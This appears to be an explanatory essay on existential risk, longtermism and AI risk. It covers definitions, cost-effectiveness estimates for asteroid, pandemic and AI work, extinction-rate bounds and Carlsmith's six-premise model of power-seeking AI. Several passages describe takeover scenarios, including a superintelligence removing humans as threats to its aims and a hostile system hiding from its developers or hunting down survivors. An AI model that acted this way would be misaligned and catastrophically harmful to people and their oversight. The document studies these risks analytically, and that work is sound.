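# Existential risk in general and AI risk in particular: what the long-run future adds to the case

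## What existential risk, longtermism and AI risk mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Researchers most often discuss the risks from nuclear war, pandemics (especially those started by an engineered virus), asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since the early 2000s, the study of these risks has developed alongside longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Worries about AI have become a large part of both. Existential risk, longtermism and AI risk are separate ideas, although people often treat them as one. One person works on AI risk because a catastrophe would cut off a vast number of future lives, and another because AI may kill people who are alive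 now. These two people may disagree about how to divide money between AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

Most writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition. In *Existential Risks*, he counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both parts but narrowed the first to premature extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord put it more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis, in *are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes Ord's explanation that he did not mean "humanity" to exclude animals, the environment or whatever species may succeed our own.

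*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, so only early extinction can be the worry. It also wouldn't be a loss in itself if our descendants evolved into a new species. And some outcomes seem about as bad as extinction even though people survive them. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The last two are cases of lock-in, meaning a state of the world that becomes very hard to change and lasts a very long time.

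Nobody can observe whether a loss is permanent. Greaves imagines an observer who lives shortly after a worldwide totalitarian takeover that AI made possible. The regime looks as if it will last forever, but there is some chance that it will fall within decades. If the definition of an existential catastrophe depends on how much value humanity actually loses, the observer cannot know whether one has taken place. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on the loss of expected value, without claiming that the argument for it is conclusive. The expected value of an option or event is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000 on average, so the expected value of spending $100 on them is 0.025 lives, although no actual donation saves a fraction of a life. Under Greaves's definition,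 the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe as soon as it destroys most of the expected value of humanity's future, even if the regime later collapses.

Greaves's definition also counts an event only if it is about as bad as early extinction or worse. This works only if early extinction is enormously bad, and some moral theories imply that it isn't. On a person-affecting view, for instance, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and early extinction is not worse for people who never come to exist. Greaves points out that people who hold such views may still want the concept, because they would also consider a permanent worldwide tyranny terrible.

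Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which no humans are left. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide from which humanity may recover. Bostrom's examples of recoverable disasters are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. The same kind of event could either cause extinction or leave survivors. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, assume that if an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hit the Earth, the chance of human extinction would be 1%. On that assumption, humans would survive 99 out of 100 such impacts. Someone who cares mainly about the deaths will worry about all 100, while someone who cares mainly about the far future will worry mostly about the one that causes extinction and any others from which civilisation never recovers.

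### Longtermism and strong longtermism

When governments take a long view of climate change and poverty, they usually look ahead a few decades, or perhaps a century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast this with the longtermist question of whether what we should do now depends on effects thousands or even millions of years away. Nuclear waste storage is one of the few matters in which people plan on anything like that scale, and longtermists think there should be many more. Longtermists can also have other priorities, and can still give most of their money to people who are poor today.

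Strong longtermism is the more demanding claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill define it precisely in two parts. In those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. By "far future" they mean everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. Suppose a government can spend a billion dollars on any cause. If strong longtermism is true, its officials can begin by asking what each option would do for people living after 2126 without missing any of the near-best options.

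Greaves and MacAskill limit the claim in two ways. They apply it only to a society or philanthropist who may spend money on any cause, and to a person choosing a career. They also make it about the world as it is, in which very little money goes to the far future. They are not sure it would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney build on this kind of doubt in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They think the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is also true.

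Neither definition mentions extinction or AI. A longtermist argument for focusing on either one depends on factual premises about which present actions have lasting effects.

### AI risk

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that the people responsible for it intend. "AI risk" here means the existential risk that comes from AI, which leaves out a great many real harms, such as biased hiring software. Writers on the subject describe four main kinds of catastrophe:

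- AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. In the version that Greaves and MacAskill summarise, a superintelligent system acquires resources and removes threats to itself in order to achieve its aims, and humans are among the threats.
- Deliberate misuse, in which people use AI to do harm that they could not have done without it, for instance to design a virus both more contagious and more lethal than natural ones.
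- Gradual loss of human influence, in which no system seizes anything. Companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI because it is cheaper or quicker, until people can no longer steer the institutions they live under.
- An entrenched regime, in which a government that gets superintelligence first uses AI police and an AI army to make rebellion impossible. Greaves and MacAskill add that a dictator could even hand over power, before dying, to an AI system with the same ideology.

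Better alignment would help with some of these risks much more than others. A takeover is the standard example of failed alignment. But the terrorist's system and the dictator's system may do exactly what their owners want, so better alignment would not stop either of them. This is one reason work on AI risk includes policy, such as cooperation between countries and companies, as well as technical research.

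The four kinds also make it harder to separate AI risk from related risks. If a group uses an AI system to design a virus and the virus kills everyone, the deaths could be counted under AI or under pandemics. Either choice is defensible, but the choice changes the totals, so anyone who compares two published estimates of "AI risk" and "pandemic risk" needs to know which one the estimators made. Not every AI catastrophe involves extinction, either. Greaves and MacAskill discuss AI in terms of how good a populous future would be, since a superintelligence in charge of the world might fill it with other minds.

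### Holding one view without the others

Concern about AI does not require longtermism. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made this point in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, addressing people who were deciding how to present the cause to outsiders. He preferred to speak of existential risk with non-philosophers, because "you and everyone you know might die" is a problem that listeners can find compelling without accepting any controversial philosophy. He added that philosophers whose real motive is the long term should say so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise base the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the deaths of people now living.

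Longtermism can also support priorities other than AI. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) lists preventing climate change and investing funds for later use among its promising actions, alongside work on AI and extinction risk. The economist Tyler Cowen argues for faster economic growth because it makes future generations richer. Investing for later suits longtermists who doubt that anyone today knows how to influence the far future. Greaves and MacAskill describe a national fund whose constitution binds it to a long-term mission. It would accumulate returns until a good enough opportunity appeared, possibly after everyone now alive had died, and might never spend anything on AI. A later government could spend the money badly, but Greaves and MacAskill think legal safeguards and compound returns would make up for that risk.

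People can also work on an existential risk without any interest in AI or the far future. In 1996 NASA, the American space agency, began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids near the Earth's orbit that might hit the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill report that by 2012 the survey had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90% of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide and, across more than 99% of the sky, all those at least 10 kilometres wide. They use the survey to support strong longtermism, but the wish to avoid an asteroid strike is enough to justify it, and a taxpayer can support it for the same reason as a flood barrier.

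### How the ideas became linked

Novelists wrote about human extinction before scholars did. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published *Le Dernier Homme* in 1805, Mary Shelley followed with *The Last Man* in 1826, and H. G. Wells wrote essays on extinction in the 1890s. Nuclear weapons made extinction a political issue, and the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 warned that a war could end the human race. In the 1980s, Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* and Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* drew attention to the future generations that would never exist if humanity died out. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, in 1951, and I. J. Good, in 1966, had already suggested that sufficiently advanced machine intelligence could be a turning point in history. These lines of thought were largely separate until Bostrom's 2002 essay listed badly programmed superintelligence alongside nuclear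 war and engineered disease, under a single definition of existential risk. A year later he argued that total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space.

Institutions followed, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Money also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI takeover a widely discussed topic, the word "longtermism" came into use in 2017, and Ord's *The Precipice* set out probabilities for AI and the other risks side by side. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give priority to preventing extinction from AI,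 as well as to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no leader of Meta had signed.

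### Three questions

The 2023 statement is a single sentence, short enough that people with quite different reasons could sign it. It does not mention future generations. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them, and it does not suggest a budget, although the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the same release that AI needed as much effort as the world had put into reducing the danger of nuclear war. Anyone who argues that AI should be the top priority has to answer three questions that the statement leaves open.

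The first question is why existential risks should come before other problems, such as malaria. The size of the future can be a large part of the answer, because malaria kills many people but does not threaten humanity's survival. Arguments about people now alive are also relevant, but they depend much more on how probable the catastrophe is.

The size of the future does much less to show why AI should come before other existential risks. Suppose that work on pandemics and work on AI would each lower the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point. Both would save the same expected amount of future, however many lives that future holds. To put AI first, one has to argue that an AI catastrophe is more likely, that the same effort would reduce the risk by more, that a pandemic would be more likely to leave survivors who rebuild, or that the world after an AI takeover would be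 worse than an empty one.

The last question is how much to spend on each risk, which the ranking does not settle. What matters to a donor is marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or effort given what others already spend. This can differ greatly from the importance of the risk itself. An asteroid impact, for example, would be as deadly now as in 1996, but Greaves and MacAskill expect further asteroid work to achieve less per dollar than the original survey did, because astronomers have already found most of the large objects. They cite an estimate that finding nearly all the remaining ones wider than 10 kilometres would cost at most another $1.2 billion.

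## The argument from the number of future lives

Derek Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars, and he thought they were wrong. With today's eight billion people, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion and the total war only 80 million more, so anyone who counts only deaths will agree with the majority. Parfit also counted the people who would never be born. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. The 80 million survivors of the 99% war could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who will ever live.

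Other philosophers have since turned this comparison into an argument about what to do. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, contains about ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each of them. More than ten trillion possible lives are then lost for every second of delay in settling it. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today could bring settlement forward by decades at most, whereas an existential catastrophe would prevent it altogether. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

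The argument holds even if humanity never leaves Earth. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) assumed only that Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10^16 lives, and lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. He proposed a rule of thumb for altruists, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe.

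In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead argued that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that this possibility makes the expected value of the future astronomically great. He added that some of the things humanity could do would change the path of our descendants "in not-ridiculously-small ways", and concluded that doing what is best for that path matters most. He recommended working on the path as a whole and not only on existential risk, which made his advice broader than Bostrom's.

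Greaves and MacAskill added costs to the argument. They needed to find at least one way of spending money that does much more good in the far future than the best near-term spending does in the near future. To represent the best near-term spending, they used malaria bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100.

### The premises

All these versions depend on the same four premises: future people count as much as present people, there may be very many of them, we can change the probability that they exist or fare well, and we should weigh uncertain outcomes by expected value.

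Philosophers have defended the view that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs for more than a century. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, names Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Parfit among its supporters. MacAskill and colleagues ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now, and they think it clear that one should save the two. Economists value a pound today above a pound in ten years because people expect to be richer by then and an extra pound does less for a rich person, but this reasoning does not apply to pain.

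Even a small discount on well-being itself would greatly reduce the weight of the far future. At 1% a year, with a constant population, everything after the first hundred years carries only about 37% of the total weight, even if the future is infinite. In a 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill used a similar calculation to concede that their argument would fail if one discounted future well-being. (They put the far future at a third of the value of the next century. The correct figure is closer to three fifths, but this doesn't affect their point.) The forum writer MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, replied that they had conceded too much, because the far future would still carry most of the weight if the population, or each person's well-being, grew faster than 1% a year for several thousand years.

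People with person-affecting views can count everyone equally, whenever they live, and still deny that it is good for there to be more people. Greaves and MacAskill's calculations assume total utilitarianism, on which every extra happy life is a gain. They argue that their conclusion also holds on several other views, but the calculations below depend on total utilitarianism.

One objection is that we may be unable to influence the far future, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict within a few years. Greaves and MacAskill agree that this is true of many decisions, but reply that some conditions of the world, which they call persistent states, last for an extremely long time once they begin. MacAskill and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about unpredictably but stays put if it drops into a hole. Human extinction is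 a persistent state because humans are very unlikely to evolve a second time. Survival is also a persistent state, though a less secure one, so changing the odds between the two has an effect that does not fade. Greaves and MacAskill add that a society with no good option today could fund research to find one, so the objection defeats their argument only if nobody is ever likely to find one.

The last premise concerns how to treat uncertainty. If expected value is the measure, a very small cut in the probability of extinction counts for as much as saving a large number of lives for certain. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, found that the argument depends heavily on this premise. Reducing existential risk is the top priority if one adds up everyone's well-being and is neutral about risk, but improving health in poor countries becomes more pressing if one relaxes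 those conditions far enough. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument may depend on their assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

### Estimating the number of future lives

Greaves and MacAskill begin by considering how long humanity might last. Homo sapiens has survived for more than 200,000 years, which suggests an expected future of at least 87,000 years if natural causes are the only danger. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years. Mass extinctions occur every 30 to 100 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. They also cite a United Nations projection that the population will plateau at around 11 billion by 2100.

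Ten billion lives per century for a million years comes to 10^14, or a hundred trillion. That is about a thousand times the number of people who have lived so far, which Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, gives as roughly 100 billion. Two further possibilities would raise the total enormously. One is settlement of other planets and stars. The other is digital sentience, meaning conscious AI, which could live in many more environments than humans can and turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. Greaves and MacAskill know of no scientific obstacle to either, and think it would be overconfident to rule them out. They take six scenarios from Newberry:

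| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

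The expected number is the average of these totals weighted by their probabilities, and the largest scenario that one takes at all seriously dominates it. Good outcomes can raise the average without limit, whereas bad outcomes can lower it only a little; a 50% chance that no more people will ever live just halves it. Someone who gives only a 0.01% probability to humans settling the Milky Way, with no digital life, adds 10^32 lives to the average. The other 99.99% then hardly matters, because even certainty of the bigger Earth-only scenario would contribute 10^18 lives, a hundred-trillionth as many.

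Greaves and MacAskill understand why people might worry that the whole argument would depend on a tiny credence in a speculative scenario, so they use three estimates.

- The main estimate is 10^24. They believe any reasonable estimate is at least this high, and a person reaches it by giving one chance in a trillion to the Milky Way scenario without digital life.
- The low estimate is 10^18, which corresponds to one chance in a billion of the Solar System scenario without digital life, and no chance at all of anything larger.
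- The restricted estimate is 10^14, for people who give zero probability to both space settlement and digital sentience.

Newberry's own estimate is about 10^30 future lives, or 10^28 if one is extremely pessimistic about the more expansive futures, so the main estimate is far from the highest. MacAskill and colleagues also reach 10^14, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the full billion years for which the Earth is habitable, with ten billion people per century. That makes the figure less dependent on the comparison with other mammals, but still open to dispute. Wilkinson cites arguments by the philosopher David Thorstad that a habitable Earth does not by itself make the expected number very large, since people may not survive to use it, but finds a reply by Richard Yetter Chappell persuasive.

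### Three calculations

Greaves and MacAskill calculate the lives gained per $100 by multiplying the number of future lives by a project's reduction in the probability of extinction, then dividing by the project's cost in hundreds of dollars. They do this for asteroids, pandemics and AI.

The best data are on asteroids. Ord puts the remaining chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next 100 years at 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that detecting the asteroid in advance would cut that chance by a twentieth, through attempts to deflect it and preparations such as bunkers and food stores. Both assumptions come from Newberry (2021), *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, which also puts the cost of further detection at no more than $1.2 billion. Multiplying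 the chance of impact by the chance of extinction and the proportional reduction gives a drop in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion, which Thornley also reports in *Summary*. On the main estimate, that drop is worth over three trillion lives, or about 300,000 for each $100 spent.

For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the risk of an extinction-level pandemic over the next century in three ways. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the highest estimate because Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider its method flawed. They take the geometric mean of the other two, which is about 1 in 22,000. The geometric mean suits numbers that are orders of magnitude apart, because an ordinary average would be about half the larger number, however small the other was. Millett and Snyder-Beattie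 estimate that spending $250 billion on stronger health systems would remove at least 1% of this risk. That is a drop of 1 in 2.2 million, or about 200 million lives per $100 on the main estimate.

The AI calculation has fewer steps, with less evidence for each. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at between 1% and 10%. They assume 0.1% over the coming century, which they regard as highly conservative, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would eliminate at least 1% of that risk. Together these figures imply that the spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, a gain of a trillion lives per $100 on the main estimate. They say that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of how cost-effective AI safety work is.

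| Use of $100 | Cost of whole project | Drop in risk | Lives gained if 10^24 to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further asteroid detection | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic prevention | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | – | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

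### Why the number of lives cannot rank the risks

AI does 5,000 times better than pandemics in every column of this table. It saves a trillion lives against 200 million, a million against 200, and 100 against 0.02. To see why, write N for the number of future lives, r for the probability of the catastrophe, f for the fraction of that probability which the spending removes, and C for the cost. The number of lives gained per dollar is

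N × r × f ÷ C

N is a factor in the results for both AI and pandemics, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. A reader who assumes a future a billion times larger than Greaves and MacAskill's will get much larger numbers for both causes, but the same ratio between them.

So the factor of 5,000 has to come from r, f and C. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 22 times the risk of an extinction-level pandemic. They use the same f, 1%, for both, but assume that removing that 1% costs 250 times less for AI. Multiplying 22 by 250 gives 5,500, which becomes 5,000 after the rounding in the table. The assumed difference in price therefore contributes more to AI's lead than the assumed difference in risk.

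The $250 billion figure is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost of a general improvement in health systems, which is not the most efficient way to prevent extinction. The $1 billion figure is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement about well-chosen AI work. They wanted to show that each cause is more cost-effective than bednets, not to rank the two, and a cautious underestimate of cost-effectiveness is enough for that. The figures are not a sound basis for ranking the causes, because nobody knows which is the greater underestimate.

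The ratio also depends heavily on the estimate of pandemic risk. Greaves and MacAskill have a good reason for setting aside the 1 in 50 estimate, but using it would reduce AI's lead from a factor of about 5,000 to about 12.

A chapter that Greaves and MacAskill wrote with Thornley in the same year also discusses asteroids and assumes 10^14 future lives. But it uses an older estimate by Jason Matheny, who thought that a $20 billion deflection system could halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. That is $400 per life, or 0.25 lives per $100. The corresponding entry in the table above is 0.00003, roughly 9,000 times lower. The projects differ, since Matheny's system would deflect asteroids and the other project would mainly look for them. But most of the gap comes from the initial risk of extinction by asteroid, which is one in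 a million for Matheny and one in 15 billion for Greaves and MacAskill. If the inputs for asteroids can vary this much, a factor of 5,000 between pandemics and AI is weak evidence about which should get additional funding.

The number of future lives does matter in the comparison with bednets, because the bednet figure doesn't depend on it. On the main and low estimates, all three kinds of extinction-risk work save more lives per $100 than bednets. On the restricted estimate, only AI work does. Pandemic prevention saves 0.02 lives per $100, against 0.025 for bednets, and would beat them if it cost slightly less. Asteroid detection falls short by a factor of nearly a thousand, though the original Spaceguard Survey beat bednets, at 0.05 lives per $100.

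On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, further asteroid detection would need about 90 quadrillion future lives to be as cost-effective as bednets, and pandemic prevention would need about 140 trillion. AI work would need only 25 billion, about three times the number of people alive today, so the case for it hardly depends on a vast future if the AI inputs are accepted. A reader who rejects those inputs still has to judge how far off they are, because even on the restricted estimate, AI work would match bednets if $1 billion bought only one four-thousandth of the assumed risk reduction.

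The figure of 0.025 lives may also understate the good that bednets do, because it leaves out their long-run effects. Greaves and MacAskill accept that distributing bednets could turn out to be the best way to benefit the far future, though they think this unlikely.

### When the number of lives does not cancel

N cancels only if every catastrophe would destroy the same amount of value. Strictly, N should be the difference between the value of the future if people avert a catastrophe and its value if they do not, and this difference can vary from one risk to another.

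*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a response posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how humans would die out. A virus that killed only humans would spare the great apes, and Bostrom thinks another intelligent species might eventually evolve, though this is far from certain and less likely if our close relatives died too. After an AI takeover, the universe might be full of other minds, whose lives could be good or bad. Preventing a takeover would save half of N if that future were half as valuable as the one humans would have made, and more than N if it were worse than an empty universe.

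The effect of this depends on how close the rival causes are initially. The future under AI would have to be worth more than 99.98% as much as the human one to cancel a 5,000-fold lead, and about 92% as much to cancel a 12-fold lead.

A person-affecting view can have a similar effect. It removes most future lives (N) from the pandemic calculation, but it can still count the existence of suffering people or other minds as bad. Thornley therefore argues that guiding the development of superintelligence remains important on these views, since it can lower the chance that the far future contains many bad lives.

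The cancelling also fails if surviving one risk leaves people in more danger than surviving another. Bostrom points out that estimating the value of reducing a risk requires estimating the chance of ruin afterwards. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum essay, suggests that a benign superintelligence in charge of the world might neutralise the other existential risks. If it did, and the chance of an AI catastrophe were 20%, preventing a pandemic before superintelligence arrived would secure only 80% of the future's expected value, because people would still have to survive AI. Getting superintelligence right would secure all of it, and so be worth 1.25 times as much. The difference would be much greater if other dangers came back every century and only AI could end them, which depends on how risk changes over time. Avoiding a takeover only by delaying superintelligence would not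 provide this protection during the delay.

Finally, the futures that could follow survival differ in value. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* objects to multiplying a cut in risk by the value of the whole future. Preventing extinction makes worthless futures less likely, but it may mostly raise the probability of modest futures and hardly raise that of the astronomically good ones that dominate the average. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, likewise rejects the idea that nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless, partly because different groups may end up dividing the future's resources between them. If preventing each catastrophe led to the same mix of futures, the average value of that mix would replace N and cancel as before. But two projects that reduce the chance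 of extinction equally could lead to different mixes. For example, a treaty that prevented a war over AI might leave governments better at cooperating for centuries, while a vaccine that stopped a pandemic might leave politics much as it was.

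## How existential risk in general is analysed, and how AI threat models differ

The size of the future cancels out of most comparisons between existential risks, so their ranking depends mainly on how likely each catastrophe is and how much anyone can do about it. Some researchers study these questions with general methods that apply to any hazard, such as working out how often species die out. Others build a threat model, a step-by-step account of how one particular harm would come about. People who study asteroids and pandemics can check one approach against the other, but those who study AI have to rely almost entirely on threat models because no AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe they worry about.

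### Natural extinction rates

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the 200,000 years that Homo sapiens has already survived to put a ceiling on the risk from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of. If the annual extinction rate μ never changes, the probability that a species survives for t years is

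e^(−μt)

If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, as ours has, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus Homo, two million years ago, lowers the probable upper limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a century, the three rates amount to extinction risks of about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

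Only survivors can do this calculation, which might bias it. If science takes a very long time to develop, every species that develops it will have a long history, however dangerous its world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, the ability to do science arrives by chance at a constant rate. If extinction were very likely, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have short histories. A long history is therefore still evidence of low risk, and correcting for the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two. The correction would be much larger if science always took about 200,000 years, but they find this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before most other humans did. The ceilings also fit the fossil record of other mammals,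 where this bias is much less of a problem.

The ceilings apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower figure implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the highest ceiling. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they call this part of their case far more speculative.

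Humans have survived long enough that anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at even 1% must rank it above all natural causes combined, but this survival record is not evidence for the 1% estimate. Our ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction. This may be the nearest precedent for losing to a more capable rival, but nobody knows how to use it to estimate the risk from AI.

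### Prevention, response and resilience

A hazard has to get past three layers of defence before it causes extinction, according to Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from the hazard is

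p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe of this kind leads to extinction. Halving any one of the three halves p. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1, because the damage is worldwide before anyone can react, so it makes more sense to look for asteroids in advance and to secure food supplies.

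Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify hazards by how they get through each layer. They ask whether people cause the hazard, how many are involved, and whether they foresee or intend the harm. A hazard can be large from the outset, grow in a few big jumps, which they call leverage, or cascade through many small steps. Four of their examples show how the classes combine:

| Example | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it ends in extinction |
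|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid causes an impact winter | Naturally | Large from the outset | Crops fail for years |
| A false alarm triggers nuclear war and a nuclear winter | By accident | Leverage | Crops fail for years |
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Through malice | Cascade | People carry the virus everywhere |
| An AI system kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives | Unforeseen | Leverage | The system deliberately reaches everyone |

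Extinction is hard to bring about by chance. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments people live in. A deliberate actor can look for survivors, anticipate their plans and respond to them, which a virus or a dust cloud cannot do. An estimate of e based on asteroids would therefore be too low for a hostile AI system. The three probabilities may also rise together, because a system that can hide from its developers may also be good at defeating whoever responds later.

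The classification helps people find weak points in their defences, but it doesn't give values for c, g or e. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI example unforeseen because nobody knew of a learning algorithm that could behave this way, but many researchers now expect something like it. By the same definitions it is now closer to an accident, so the recommended prevention changes from scanning for unknown dangers to failsafe design and safety rules.

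### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom took a more general approach to new technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. He imagined, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physics happens to make nuclear weapons difficult and expensive to build, but nobody knew that in advance.

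Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually produce a technology that makes devastation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, no state can reliably stop every small group from doing something forbidden, no authority can make all states cooperate, and a few people want to cause destruction. Bostrom suggests that much stronger policing and global governance could protect a vulnerable world, but he recognises that both could make a permanent tyranny easier to establish.

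If the hypothesis is true, having survived every invention so far is only weak evidence that the next one is safe. But the hypothesis includes no estimate of how many black balls are in the urn, and it does not identify AI as one. AI could be dangerous in itself, or it could make other black balls, such as an easily made virus, quicker to find. Judging which of these is likely requires an account of what would happen.

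### Power-seeking by misaligned systems

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the most detailed threat model for AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided it into six premises and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that plan and act | 65% | 65% |
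| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Changing the probability of one premise changes the result in proportion. A reader impressed by progress since 2021 might raise the first premise to 95%, which gives 7.5%. Doubling the third, on alignment, to 80% gives about 10%. Raising the last to 100% hardly matters, because it was already nearly certain. A sceptic who cuts both the third and the fourth to a quarter of Carlsmith's figures gets 0.3%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

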